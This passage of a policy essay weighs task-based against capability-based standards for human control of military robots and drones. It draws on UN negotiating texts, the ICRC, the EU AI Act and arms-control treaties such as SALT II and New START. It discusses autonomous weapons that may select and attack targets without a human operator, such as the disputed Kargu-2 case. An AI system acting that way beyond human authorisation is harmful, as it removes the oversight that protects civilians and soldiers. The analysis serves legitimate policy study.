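These reasons apply unevenly to the brigade's unarmed missions. A robot delivering water can kill someone by mistake, so a person should be able to catch its mistakes, but nobody has to tell a soldier from a civilian or weigh civilian deaths against a military gain. Accountability is also simpler because, if the robot runs someone over, investigators can look for carelessness by the driver or a fault in the brakes, as they would after a truck accident.

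The argument from moral agency, that machines shouldn't make decisions about life and death, is a harder problem for the task standard. It applies to automatic triage as well as automatic shooting, because software that chooses which of two wounded soldiers a robot fetches first is making such a decision without using force. Supporters of the standard can reply that triage is a task, so the standard can require strict control of it. That reply works, but they can then no longer assume that benign missions need only light control.

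The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) focuses on the use of force. Its 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, which it has since updated, defines autonomous weapon systems much as the US directive does and excludes systems that are autonomous only in navigation. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose behaviour users can't sufficiently predict, and those "designed or used to target humans directly". It would limit the rest by type of target, area, duration and situation, and require human supervision.

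On this view, an autopilot on Monday's robot raises none of the ICRC's concerns about autonomous weapons. That supports separating steering from shooting more strongly than it supports light rules on supply runs, because a paper about weapons need not cover how closely people should watch a robot carrying water. The phrase "designed or used" also goes beyond a task standard, since a turret designed to find and shoot people would fall under the ban even if its owners had so far used it only on water deliveries.

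### What people in nine countries think

Ordinary people also seem to treat force as special. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, report a preregistered survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. The polling company Ipsos ran it in January 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a seven-point scale. The uses differed in whether they involved lethal force and in how much they left to the machine:

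| | Decision support | Human in the loop | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommending safe evacuation routes | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identifying targets for future air strikes | Suggesting attack options during combat | Detecting and destroying enemy units with no human intervention |

In every country, average support was higher for the non-lethal uses than for the lethal ones. The gap was widest in the European samples and smaller in China and Taiwan. Support for the three non-lethal uses was fairly similar, whereas support for the lethal uses fell as the machine took over more of the decision. The system that destroys enemy units by itself came last in all nine countries. Even so, its average score fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The paper gives the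 midpoint as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.)

Jungherr and his co-authors also measured principled opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions. It had almost no association with support for the six uses taken together (a standardised coefficient of −0.02), but in a follow-up analysis they hadn't preregistered, it had a clear negative association with support for the autonomous lethal system (−0.17). People who object to machines making these decisions don't seem to extend the objection to military AI in general.

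This fits the idea that the use of force calls for strict control. But the survey can't show that people prefer a task standard to a capability standard, because no question described an unarmed machine that its owners could arm. No question described a robot carrying supplies or a patient either, and nobody surveyed Ukrainians, who have the most experience with such robots. Some of the uses labelled non-lethal can also lead to deaths, since an army that finds an enemy supply route in a satellite image may well bomb it.

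### Five levels and a strict default

If control should vary with the task, someone has to say how much each task needs. Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, on which human control decreases from L1 to L5. The last column applies it to the gun on Wednesday's robot:

| Level | Who does what | On the brigade's robot |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects targets and starts any attack | The gunner finds a target on camera and fires |
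| L2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | Software outlines several figures and the gunner picks one |
| L3 | A program selects targets and a person must approve | Software picks one figure and waits for the gunner's consent |
| L4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can override it | The turret fires by itself while the gunner watches, ready to stop it |
| L5 | A program selects and attacks, following goals set in advance | The turret fires by itself for the whole mission |

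If-then rules would set the level of human control for each use of a weapon, based on what the mission is, where it takes place and how the machine carries it out. For example, if a system defends a base or vehicle with people inside, then L4 may be enough. That exception would cover Phalanx and Iron Dome, which shoot down incoming missiles or rockets too fast for a person to approve each shot. L3 may be enough for targets that planners have already identified and mapped. A machine that loiters, learns or works in a swarm is harder to predict, so it requires more human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider L5 incompatible with meaningful human control.

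Any use without its own rule falls under a strict default of L1 or L2, and only international agreement can create an exception. A gunner who accepts the only figure outlined by an aiming aid is working at L3, so the brigade would need such an exception before using its turret that way. If the aid outlined several figures to choose from, the gunner would be at L2 and within the default, although someone with two seconds to decide may not choose much more carefully.

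The model varies control with the task, but it isn't a pure task standard. It also includes loitering and learning, which are machine capabilities and so count in the "how" part of a rule. The model covers only weapon systems, so it assigns no level of control to Monday's robot.

The strict default could also cover shared platforms. Weapon rules would then apply to every mission unless it met a written description of a benign one, such as "supplies for our own troops, gun module removed, no link to targeting software". Whoever wanted lighter rules would have to show that the mission met the description. This would address a common worry about task standards, that a crew could escape strict control simply by calling its mission a supply run. Honest crews would have a little more paperwork.

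### The UN text and the November conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular weapons such as blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group adopted a report with elements for a possible instrument. The report's central paragraph, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as at least one weapon and other technology "operating together". The combination must be "capable of" identifying, choosing and lethally attacking a target without a human operator intervening.

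That list includes the functions that matter under the task standard and leaves out carrying, navigating and evacuating. But the words "capable of" make coverage depend on what a system can do rather than on its task, and the group's chair made clear that this was deliberate. According to a United Nations transcript made by speech recognition, he told delegates that neither a system's design purpose nor its primary function affects whether the description covers it. The group had considered proposals to use purpose and hadn't adopted them.

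The expert group used capability to decide which machines any rules would cover. For the brigade, its description would include a robot with a turret that can find and kill people by itself, even on a day when it carried only water, but not a cargo robot with no weapon.

The task does affect what such rules would require. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), tied human judgement and control to the lawful "use and effects" of these weapons. Its suggested measures included limits on target types, area, duration and the number of engagements. Nearly all of these limits would be irrelevant when a robot delivers water with its turret switched off. However, the draft also applied its requirements to design and development, and a designer would have to meet those regardless of the robot's task on a given day.

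The group later changed that draft. According to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine 한겨레21, wording on human control and protection dropped out of the UN text. Some of that wording must have survived, because on the final day Turkey's delegate referred to mentions of control and human judgement throughout the text. She added that nobody should read them as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

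None of this is binding yet. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the treaty's 128 member states met in Geneva in November 2026 and failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. A clear majority had at first backed talks on a binding protocol by 2028, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and early on 21 November the conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of uncertain legal status. Løvold and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) both favour a treaty and blame Russia and the United States. The September description is therefore a starting point for more talks, and any state can block a change to it or a rule built on it.

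National policy can follow the task standard more closely, and the US directive on autonomy in weapons exempts unarmed platforms altogether.

### Two laws that already sort by purpose

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, add that the Act covers military systems used, even temporarily, for civilian or humanitarian purposes, and systems sold for both military and civilian purposes.

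Suppose an army in an EU member state sent a self-driving ammunition robot to fetch wounded civilians, much as Ukraine's K-2 brigade did with one of its supply robots. The EU AI Act might well apply to the robot's software for that trip because of its new purpose, even though the platform and software were unchanged.

The EU AI Act exempts military uses of AI whether or not they involve force, so an army's water runs are exempt along with its machine-gun attacks. A civilian task can therefore be regulated more heavily than a more dangerous military one. Software for triaging emergency patients counts as high-risk under the Act, so its makers must design it in a way that lets people oversee it effectively, but the Act imposes no such duty on software that aims an army's guns. EU lawmakers exempted military uses because they left them to national governments and international law, not because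 they concluded that guns need less oversight. The Act is good evidence that legislators can regulate one system differently depending on its use, but it doesn't show how much control a supply run needs.

A closer precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Chlorine killed soldiers in the First World War and now disinfects drinking water, so negotiators could hardly ban it outright. They classed toxic chemicals as chemical weapons unless their owner intends them for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack. They also required the types and quantities to be consistent with that purpose. A waterworks could therefore justify keeping tonnes of chlorine, but not sarin or far more chlorine than it needs to treat water.

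The rule on types and quantities matters because anyone can declare a harmless purpose. A similar test would work fairly well for robots. A brigade that registers 40 robots for supply has no obvious need for 40 gun modules, and an inspector could count the modules. Target-recognition chips would be harder to find, and the brigade could justify them more easily, because a camera that recognises people also helps a robot avoid running them over.

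The comparison has limits. The convention applies to what a state holds, and stockpiles change slowly enough for inspectors to visit. A brigade can change a robot's task in an afternoon, and no international inspectorate visits its workshop. The convention also bans munitions specifically designed to poison people, whatever the holder's purpose, so a waterworks couldn't keep a chlorine shell even if it promised never to fire it.

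### Carrying ammunition

The claim that benign missions use no force looks weakest when the cargo is ammunition, because the robot carries rounds for someone else to fire. The usual reply is that the soldier who receives them decides whether to fire and at whom, so that soldier still controls the force. Armies have never asked the truck drivers who deliver ammunition to approve targets. If the rounds are for a turret that picks its own targets, the argument for strict control applies to the turret, since supervising the delivery robot would not improve the turret's targeting.

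Explosives are harder to classify by task because a robot can either deliver 100 kilograms of them to friendly engineers or drive them into an enemy dugout and blow up. The platform, the load and most of the route might be identical. The missions differ in where the robot stops and whether anyone can set off the charge while it is still on board. A workable task standard would therefore have to depend on whether a detonator is connected, regardless of what the crew calls the cargo.

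### A rescue drone that sees a target

Suppose a heavy drone is on its way to a wounded soldier when its camera picks up an enemy mortar crew. The pilot reports the crew's position, and ten minutes later artillery kills them. The drone applied no force and went on to rescue the soldier, but it also helped to select a target.

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) distinguishes systems that inform a decision to use violence from weapons that engage targets themselves. The drone only informed a decision. The law of war requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. Sari argues that this duty concerns the particular person or object under attack and lasts until someone has identified it. Here the duty falls on the artillery commander, who has to consider whether the mortar crew is still there and whether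 civilians have arrived since, so the rescue pilot doesn't need a weapons officer on board.

The reply is less convincing if no people are involved between the camera and the gun. Software on the drone might detect the mortar and send its coordinates straight to an autonomous weapon while the pilot thinks only about the patient. EJIL: Talk! raises this problem with the UN text. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon, which would have excluded a weather station whose data a missile battery could do without. The looser phrase "operating together" might include sensors that are merely able to feed a targeting process. The expert group's chair said the new wording meant the same as the old, but the analysis casts doubt on that.

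Under a task standard, a drone's flight can still count as a rescue when its data link has become part of an attack. Human control should then apply to the link, so that no coordinates reach a weapon until one person has decided to send them and a second has checked the target. This rule would slow some lawful strikes and be hard to enforce, because nobody on the ground can tell where a drone is sending its video.

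### A robot used as bait

An army can send an unarmed robot across a field to make hidden enemy gunners reveal themselves. The robot applies no force, and the army's gunners then decide whether to shoot back. Everything said about ammunition seems to apply here too.

A decoy, however, works by attracting fire, so whoever chooses its route influences where the shells land. If it drives past an occupied farmhouse, the people inside may die even though neither the robot nor its operator has attacked anyone. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires parties, as far as feasible, to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. A person should therefore choose the decoy's route.

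The definition of a benign mission is too broad if it covers every mission in which the platform itself applies no force. Counting anything that contributes to force would be worse, because food, water and batteries keep soldiers fighting, so hardly any military supply run would remain benign. A better test is whether the platform helps to determine who or what gets hit. A decoy or a camera that feeds a gun does, but a platform carrying ammunition normally doesn't. The uncrewed boat that landed an armed robot on Kinburn Spit is a borderline case even under this test, because its landing place determined who was within range but the gunner presumably chose the target.

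### When the mission changes on the way

In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue against definitions that depend on the purpose of a deployment. They imagine autonomous drones that carry missiles but are sent only to scout. Under such a definition, the drones would become autonomous weapons only if their overseers switched them to strike mode in mid-air. A self-driving car would likewise be an autonomous weapon while an insurgent used it to ram the gates of a base. Lundgren and Wood find it more natural to say that the insurgent is using a car as a weapon.

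They are right about definitions, but the task standard doesn't require defining weapons by purpose. A missile-armed drone can always count as a weapon system while the human control it requires varies with its use. The law treats a police officer's pistol in roughly this way. It is always a weapon, but the rules for drawing it are stricter than the rules for wearing it.

Setting control by task is still difficult in practice when a drone switches from scouting to striking during a flight. Whoever planned the flight arranged the control that scouting needs, which may be one distracted supervisor and a poor link. When the drone finds a target worth striking, the people and connection needed for a lawful strike may not be there, and the crew will be strongly tempted to strike anyway. A supporter of task-based control would answer that the crew must have strike-level control in place before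 the switch, and must let the target go if they can't arrange it in time. Some proposals go further and put the strictest check on the switch itself.

The machine must also be unable to switch tasks by itself. The 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS included a measure to stop these weapons from significantly modifying their own mission parameters without human intervention. A similar measure probably survived into the September report, since Turkey stated that one of the report's paragraphs didn't rule out autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within limits that a person had already authorised. Self-protection is worrying because a robot allowed to shoot to protect itself could turn a supply run into a firefight without anyone changing its mission.

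Ground robots rarely face this problem in its pure form, because someone has to mount the gun before they can attack. But a robot returning from an attack might pick up a wounded soldier with its gun still mounted and loaded. No single level of control would then suit both tasks. The gunner would have to keep full control of the weapon or unload it, while the driver went slowly for the patient's sake. If the link failed, the robot could be allowed to bring the patient back by itself, provided that its gun couldn't fire.

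## Setting control by capability

A capability standard gives more weight to what a robot can do than to its current mission. If a crew uses an armed robot's return trip to rescue a patient, the robot's gun can still fire, so it would face the same rules as a robot on its way to attack a dugout.

### Two meanings of "able"

The standard doesn't settle whether "able" refers to installed capability, meaning the robot as now equipped, or to convertible capability, meaning the robot as its users could alter it. Quite ordinary situations separate the two:

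| State of the brigade's robot | Judged by installed capability | Judged by convertible capability |
|---|---|---|
| Gun fitted but switched off | Strict control, because it can shoot | Strict control |
| Gun in the depot | Lighter control, because it can't shoot | Strict control, because the workshop can mount the gun |
| Targeting software loaded, no gun | Lighter control, because it can pick out a person but can't shoot one | Strict control, because adding a gun could make it an autonomous weapon system |

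"Switched off" can mean different things. If the gunner can turn the weapon on from a console, it makes little difference that it is off. If the crew has locked the ammunition in a depot, the robot can't shoot anyone, although a soldier could reload it quickly. A rule based on installed capability, read literally, would exempt the unloaded robot from the controls on armed ones, and many people would think that too lenient.

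The robot with targeting software and no gun is the most awkward case. It can perform only one of the two critical functions, because it can select a target but not attack it. If a workshop mounted a gun on an ordinary supply robot, the result would be a remotely operated weapon. If it mounted a gun on this robot and connected the chip to the trigger, the robot would find and shoot people by itself. Yet the crew may have installed the software only to stop the robot from running people over.

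Asking how much work the conversion takes could narrow the gap between the two readings. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, propose something similar for AI models. They would call a model weaponised if somebody deliberately uses it to cause harm or it has an "objective immediate capability" to do so. They also count harm that a user could cause with cheap modifications. They exclude a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to recognise military targets.

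By that test, a gun in the brigade's own depot would probably count, and a gun that nobody has designed yet would not. For cases between these, someone has to set a limit in hours, tools or money, and any figure will be somewhat arbitrary. For example, DevDroid's armed robot costs the Ukrainian military about $20,000 more than its average robot, which is a small sum for an army but a large one for a volunteer rescue group.

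### Checking machines instead of missions

Supporters of a capability standard can argue for it like this:

1. A crew can change a robot's mission faster than anyone outside the unit can follow.
2. Outsiders can inspect a machine's hardware, but they can't inspect its crew's intentions.
3. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a crew is obeying a rule tied to missions.
4. A rule on human control should be one that outsiders can check.
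5. The control required should therefore depend on what the machine can do.

The claim about speed is hard to dispute for ground robots. An inspector who saw a robot carrying a stretcher in the morning would know little about what it would be used for that evening.

The claim about hardware is weaker, because much of what a modern robot can do depends on software. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that arms-control inspectors have relied on physical measurements that other experts can repeat. They find no equivalent for AI, because the methods for working out what a neural network is doing aren't yet good enough to convince everyone. They are mostly worried about large models in military command systems, but a target-recognition chip on a robot poses a smaller version of the same problem, because an inspector can't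 tell by looking at it whether it detects obstacles or people to shoot.

Inspectors can do better by checking that a component is absent. If nothing connects the robot's computer to its trigger, the software can't fire the gun, however well it recognises soldiers. This is a reason to regulate mounts, connectors and wiring rather than everything a machine might be able to do.

Two hostile governments can't rely on each other's word about missions, so a treaty between them needs a standard that each can check. Within the Ukrainian army, units already log their missions in Delta, and a brigade commander can ask the crew what the robot did and who was controlling it. The logs are imperfect, but they make a task standard much easier to enforce inside an army than across a front line. The need for outside checking is therefore a good argument when drafting treaties but a fairly weak one when writing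 an army's own orders.

### The Altius and its operator

Some weapons can already do more by themselves than their users let them. Anduril, a US defence company, makes the Altius 600 and 700 drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the company has marketed the Altius as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator watches and can intervene. In the field, the operator reportedly has to decide whether to attack each target the drone finds. The evidence for this is the seller's own account, given in a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive.

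The Altius is an autonomous weapon system if classified by its installed capability, because it could select and attack a target without anyone's consent. Its reported use, however, fits the Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets an operator has selected. Just Security classifies it as semi-autonomous, arguing that a weapon is autonomous under the Pentagon's directive only if it is both able and authorised to act alone.

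If strict control means that a person approves each target, the capability standard would not require these operators to change anything, since they reportedly do this already. If somebody later decided to drop the approval step, that would break the strict rules, which would already cover the drone because of its capability. Under a standard based on use, the drone would enter a stricter category only when its users made that change, and few people outside the unit would know.

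How easily a drone's users could remove human control depends on what enforces it. That might be an order, a software setting, or a circuit that can't release the weapon without a signal from the operator. An order can be changed in a sentence and a setting with a few keystrokes. Only the circuit limits what the drone can do as equipped, and it is the only one an inspector could examine with much confidence.

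Just Security notes that policies requiring an operator's approval often reflect technical weaknesses, such as the risk of hacking or of attacks on the wrong target. As engineers fix those weaknesses, armies will have less reason to keep the requirement.

It can be hard to establish what a weapon did, as a dispute over the Kargu-2 attack drone in Libya shows. A 2021 United Nations report described the drone's possible use there against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously. STM, the Turkish manufacturer, disputes this and maintains that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. People who examined a captured Kargu-2 could learn its capabilities but might never learn how it had operated in a particular attack.

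### Counting missiles by their tests

For decades, arms-control negotiators have faced the problem of machines with several possible uses. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, limited each side's long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers. It set a lower limit for launchers of missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. The lower limit was difficult to check because satellites cannot show how many warheads a missile in its silo carries.

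The negotiators based the count on flight tests, which the other side could watch from a distance. Under the text in the State Department's *SALT II* (1979), if either side had tested a missile type with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying several. The Soviet RS-18 had flown both with one warhead and with several, so every RS-18 counted this way. Likewise, once a launcher type had been developed and tested for multiple-warhead missiles, every launcher of that type counted as a launcher of such missiles, apart from some used for testing and training.

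This was a capability standard with an unusually clear test. A government could not lower its count by claiming that a particular missile carried only one warhead. But such a count is a poor measure of the weapons actually deployed. The United States had tested its Minuteman III with seven warheads and deployed it with no more than three. The negotiators addressed that gap with a separate American promise not to test or deploy the missile with more than three.

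Bombers needed a different rule, since an aircraft can switch from carrying bombs to carrying fuel without any flight test. SALT II counted every aircraft of a heavy-bomber type, whatever its stated use, unless it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that showed it could not serve as a heavy bomber. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev aircraft, built to a bomber design, as tankers, and it agreed to give them such features within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

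For existing heavy bombers such as the B-52, the treaty accepted a weaker sign that an aircraft wasn't equipped for long-range cruise missiles. The aircraft had to look different from the outside, but the difference didn't have to limit what it could do. On a supply robot, a missing gun mount would be a functional difference. White paint would be cheaper, but it would be only a visible difference and wouldn't stop anyone from attaching a gun.

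SALT II covered unmanned aircraft. If either side had flight-tested or deployed one to deliver weapons, all vehicles of that type counted as weapon carriers. Neither side could convert unarmed drones into cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres, or convert such missiles into unarmed drones. Under a similar rule for ground robots, every TerMIT in Ukraine would count as a weapon carrier, including those that had only ever carried water, because the 123rd Brigade has mounted a grenade launcher on one. The manufacturer could avoid this by building a visibly different supply version that can't take a weapon, but the army would lose much of the versatility that makes the robot useful.

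The negotiators made exceptions where the counting rules didn't suit them. They classed the Soviet Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine aircraft, as a different type from the Tupolev-95 bomber. The two sides disagreed about the range of the Soviet Backfire bomber and left it out of the count. Instead, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev promised to build no more than 30 a year, as documents reproduced by FAS (1979) show. Neither country ratified the treaty, but both kept to its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

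### Taking the nuclear wiring out of a bomber

New START, the US-Russian treaty that took effect in 2011, allowed each side to remove a bomber from the count without destroying it. The owner had to make the aircraft incapable of using nuclear weapons, and the other side had to be able to confirm this. *New START ABA*, the US government's commentary, explains that the owner also had to exhibit the first converted aircraft of each type so that inspectors would know which features to look for on the rest.

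Between 2015 and 2017 the US Air Force converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons. A Russian letter from 2018, described in TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable*, lists the changes. Technicians removed a connection box, cable connectors and a switch that enables the nuclear weapons. They fitted a plate where the switch had been and capped the loose wires. A pair of large antennas on the rear fuselage distinguishes the bombers that kept their nuclear role.

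In effect, New START limited installed capability but allowed a good deal of capability that could be added by conversion. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017) describes the treaty's conversion and elimination rules as far less demanding than those of the original START treaty. The looser rules made conversion cheaper but also easier to undo.

Russia complained in February 2018 that it couldn't confirm that the converted B-52s, or 56 converted missile tubes on American submarines, were incapable of nuclear use. *New START controversies* (2018), an article on a website about Russia's nuclear forces, examines the complaint. The US Navy had apparently removed the gas generators that push missiles out of the tubes and bolted the covers shut. The United States replied that New START didn't require conversions to be permanent and that Russian inspectors could always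 come back and look. The article's author at first thought Russia "probably has a point", but became less sure after finding that the treaty's protocol listed removing critical components as an acceptable method.

New START provided no good remedy for disputes over new conversion methods. According to *New START ABA*, a government that developed a new method had to discuss and demonstrate it if the other side asked, but could keep using it in the meantime. The other side's right to confirm a conversion was therefore weaker than a right to approve it.

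Reversing the conversion is cheap. The Air Force estimated that restoring nuclear capability to about 30 B-52s would cost $4.5 million, or about $150,000 per aircraft, as Albon reported in *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million* (2024). Scappatura and Tanter (2026), in *After New START*, quote a former B-52 pilot who called the partial conversion a hedge against future uncertainty. Congress authorised the Air Force to reverse it once New START lapsed, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor, as Liang reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026). The Air Force then told TWZ that it could make all 76 of its B-52s nuclear-capable if the president ordered it.

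A brigade could remove a robot's gun mount and cap the cable that would carry firing commands, much as the United States converted B-52 bombers under New START. An inspector could confirm both changes in a few minutes. But the brigade could later reverse them, so inspections would have to continue, and those under New START stopped well before the treaty expired. Robots would also be harder to monitor because they are far easier to hide than B-52s and there are many more of them. Russia had only a few dozen converted bombers to track, while Ukraine had ordered more than 22,000 ground robots by August 2026.

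### When is a drone a missile?

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors could check part of the ban with instruments. Two Soviet missiles, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, looked the same from outside, according to Fujimoto and Benz, so inspectors measured the neutrons from their warheads to tell them apart.

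The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays up through aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, which also describes a large drone. Russia's foreign ministry complained that armed American drones fell under the treaty's definition of ground-based cruise missiles, as reported in The Moscow Times' *Russia Shrugs Off U.S. Accusations of Nuclear Treaty Violation*. The complaint was partly a counterattack, because the ministry made it while rejecting American accusations that Russia had built a banned missile.

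The United States replied that a missile flies one way, whereas a drone returns and flies again. The Russian state outlet Sputnik (2019) objected that the treaty's definition of a missile wasn't limited to one-way systems. Sputnik is hardly neutral, but the definition it quotes doesn't mention a return flight.

In its answer, the United States also moved away from capability and defended its drones by their normal use, which is close to a task standard. An operator can fly a reusable drone into a building, so whether it returns depends partly on the mission. A narrower definition, such as a vehicle that destroys itself when it attacks, would have been a more honest way to exclude the drones, but the negotiators of 1987 had little reason to write one.

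The United States based its own accusation that Russia had violated the INF Treaty on a missile's flight tests, not on a guess about how far it might fly with a bigger fuel tank. SIPRI's *Russian and US policies on the INF Treaty endanger arms control* quotes Rose Gottemoeller, then a senior US arms-control official, saying in 2015 that Russia had flight-tested the missile at banned ranges. A test gives both sides something specific to argue about, though Russia still denied the violation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) records that the treaty ended on 2 August 2019, after the United States withdrew. The two governments never agreed on how to classify armed drones under it.

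### Three hundred kilometres and half a tonne

Exporters can define a missile by numbers instead of words. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary arrangement among states that coordinate their export rules for missiles and drones. Its strictest category covers systems that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and members are supposed to refuse nearly all such exports. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* calls this a "strong presumption of denial".

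The test is easy to apply because engineers can calculate range and payload without asking what a buyer plans to do, but it covers aircraft with very different jobs. The Reaper fires missiles, while the Global Hawk carries cameras and radar for reconnaissance. Both fell under the rule because an aircraft that can carry half a tonne of sensors might carry the same weight of explosives. The Predator flew as an unarmed reconnaissance drone before the US Air Force armed it, which suggests this worry was reasonable.

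The United States has loosened the rule in stages without changing the numbers. In July 2020 it decided to treat some drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as part of the less restricted category. Shephard Media's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy* reports that close allies opposed the decision. The Biden administration kept the change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. In September 2025 the State Department went further and began to review drone exports much as it reviews sales of fighter jets such as the F-16, according to Gordon's *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* cites a report that this could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reaper drones.

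There is a case for each change. Slow drones are easier to shoot down than ballistic missiles, and a fighter jet can carry far more than a Reaper. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* argues that the United States should reform the regime more radically and supply more missiles and drones to selected partners. But the Reaper's range and payload did not change in September 2025. Anyone could still check which side of the regime's threshold it was on, but the answer no longer determined whether the United States would sell it.

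Gupta and Reddie describe a similar pattern in American controls on AI chips, arguing that officials can easily renegotiate a numerical threshold when nobody has defined the harm it is meant to prevent. The MTCR is a partial counterexample. Its members had a fairly clear purpose, to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, but commercial and diplomatic pressure weakened the threshold anyway. Defining the harm well probably helps, but it won't stop a government that wants to sell from weakening the threshold.

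### Almost any vehicle can carry a weapon

The main objection to the capability standard is that it would require strict control of nearly every military vehicle, along with many farm machines and delivery drones, because they can be converted into weapons. Soldiers have mounted machine guns on pickup trucks for generations, and a Ukrainian crew can turn a supply robot into a bomb by loading its deck with explosives. Ground robots in Ukraine show how burdensome the standard could be.

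Ukrainian units completed about 25,000 ground-robot missions in August 2026. Suppose 2 percent of them, or 500, involved combat. If strict control added one hour of a supervisor's time to every mission because every robot could carry a gun, supervisors would work 25,000 extra hours that month, equivalent to roughly 145 people working 40-hour weeks. About 98 percent of those hours would go to missions without combat.

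This calculation applies the 3rd Assault Brigade's ratio to the whole force, and other brigades may use their robots differently. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figure. Even if 10 percent of missions involved combat, 22,500 of the hours would still go to non-combat missions.

Some of those hours would prevent accidents, but a bumper that stops the motors could prevent many of those accidents without anyone trained to judge targets.

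The objection is much weaker against a standard based on installed capability. Only robots with a weapon fitted would need the extra hour, so the total would fall to about 500 hours, plus some time for armed robots on other errands. The drawback is that the standard would not cover the gun in the depot until someone mounted it.

An army could inspect each robot once instead of spending an hour on strict control for every trip, because a robot's capability stays the same between trips unless it is modified. New START's inspectors examined converted bombers in much the same way. Inspecting 22,000 robots for an hour each would take 22,000 hours, less than one month of the extra supervision. The army would have to repeat the inspection after modifications, and it might miss some of those, but the time spent on control would no longer rise with every delivery of water.

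### Drawing the line more narrowly

Supporters of a capability standard can also answer the objection with thresholds that exclude most machines. The US Commerce Department changed several of its thresholds for drones in August 2026, according to Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*. Under the old rule, a drone that could fly for 30 minutes might need an export licence, which covered most commercial models. The new rule raises that limit to three hours. Drones that stay below the new limit and fly less than 300 kilometres can be exported to most countries without a licence, unless they contain certain sensitive equipment.

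The exception deals with removable parts. The department didn't want adversaries to buy a cheap, short-range drone just to unscrew its expensive thermal camera and use it elsewhere, so it kept stricter controls on drones with specified cameras, lasers or navigation sensors. It also kept licensing rules that depend on whether the buyer is a military or plans a military use. The thresholds exclude most harmless drones, and the other rules cover some dangerous sales that the thresholds miss.

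Such thresholds still leave room for evasion. A manufacturer could sell a drone that flies for two hours and fifty minutes and let the buyer fit a larger battery. The limit applies to the drone as sold, so convertible capability remains a problem, though a milder one.

Flight time and range would be poor tests for the brigade's robot. A payload limit would be worse, since a TerMIT can carry 300 kilograms of water or 300 kilograms of explosives. Any limit low enough to cover robot bombs would also cover every useful supply robot. A better test would be whether the robot has the parts a gun needs, such as a reinforced mount and a cable for firing commands. A supply robot without them would fall outside the strict rules, even if a mechanic could add them in a week.

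If the main worry is machines that choose their own targets, strict rules could be narrower still, applying only to robots that have both software able to select a person as a target and a connection through which that software could fire a weapon. A robot bomb with a human driver wouldn't be covered, because the driver decides where it goes and when it explodes. It would still need a person in control, but not special rules for autonomy. A robot with targeting software and no gun would be covered if it had a turret socket connected to the chip running that software. Its builders could avoid the strict rules by leaving the socket out, and the robot could still use the software to avoid running people over.

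## Weapons reviews and changes of payload or software

Such a rule requires someone to open up the robot and check whether the chip can operate the trigger. Many armies already employ lawyers and engineers to examine new weapons before soldiers use them, a process called a weapons review. This review is the obvious time to catch a supply robot that is becoming a weapon, but reviewers usually see a machine around the time the army buys it, and a brigade workshop may mount a gun on it years later.

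### What Article 36 requires

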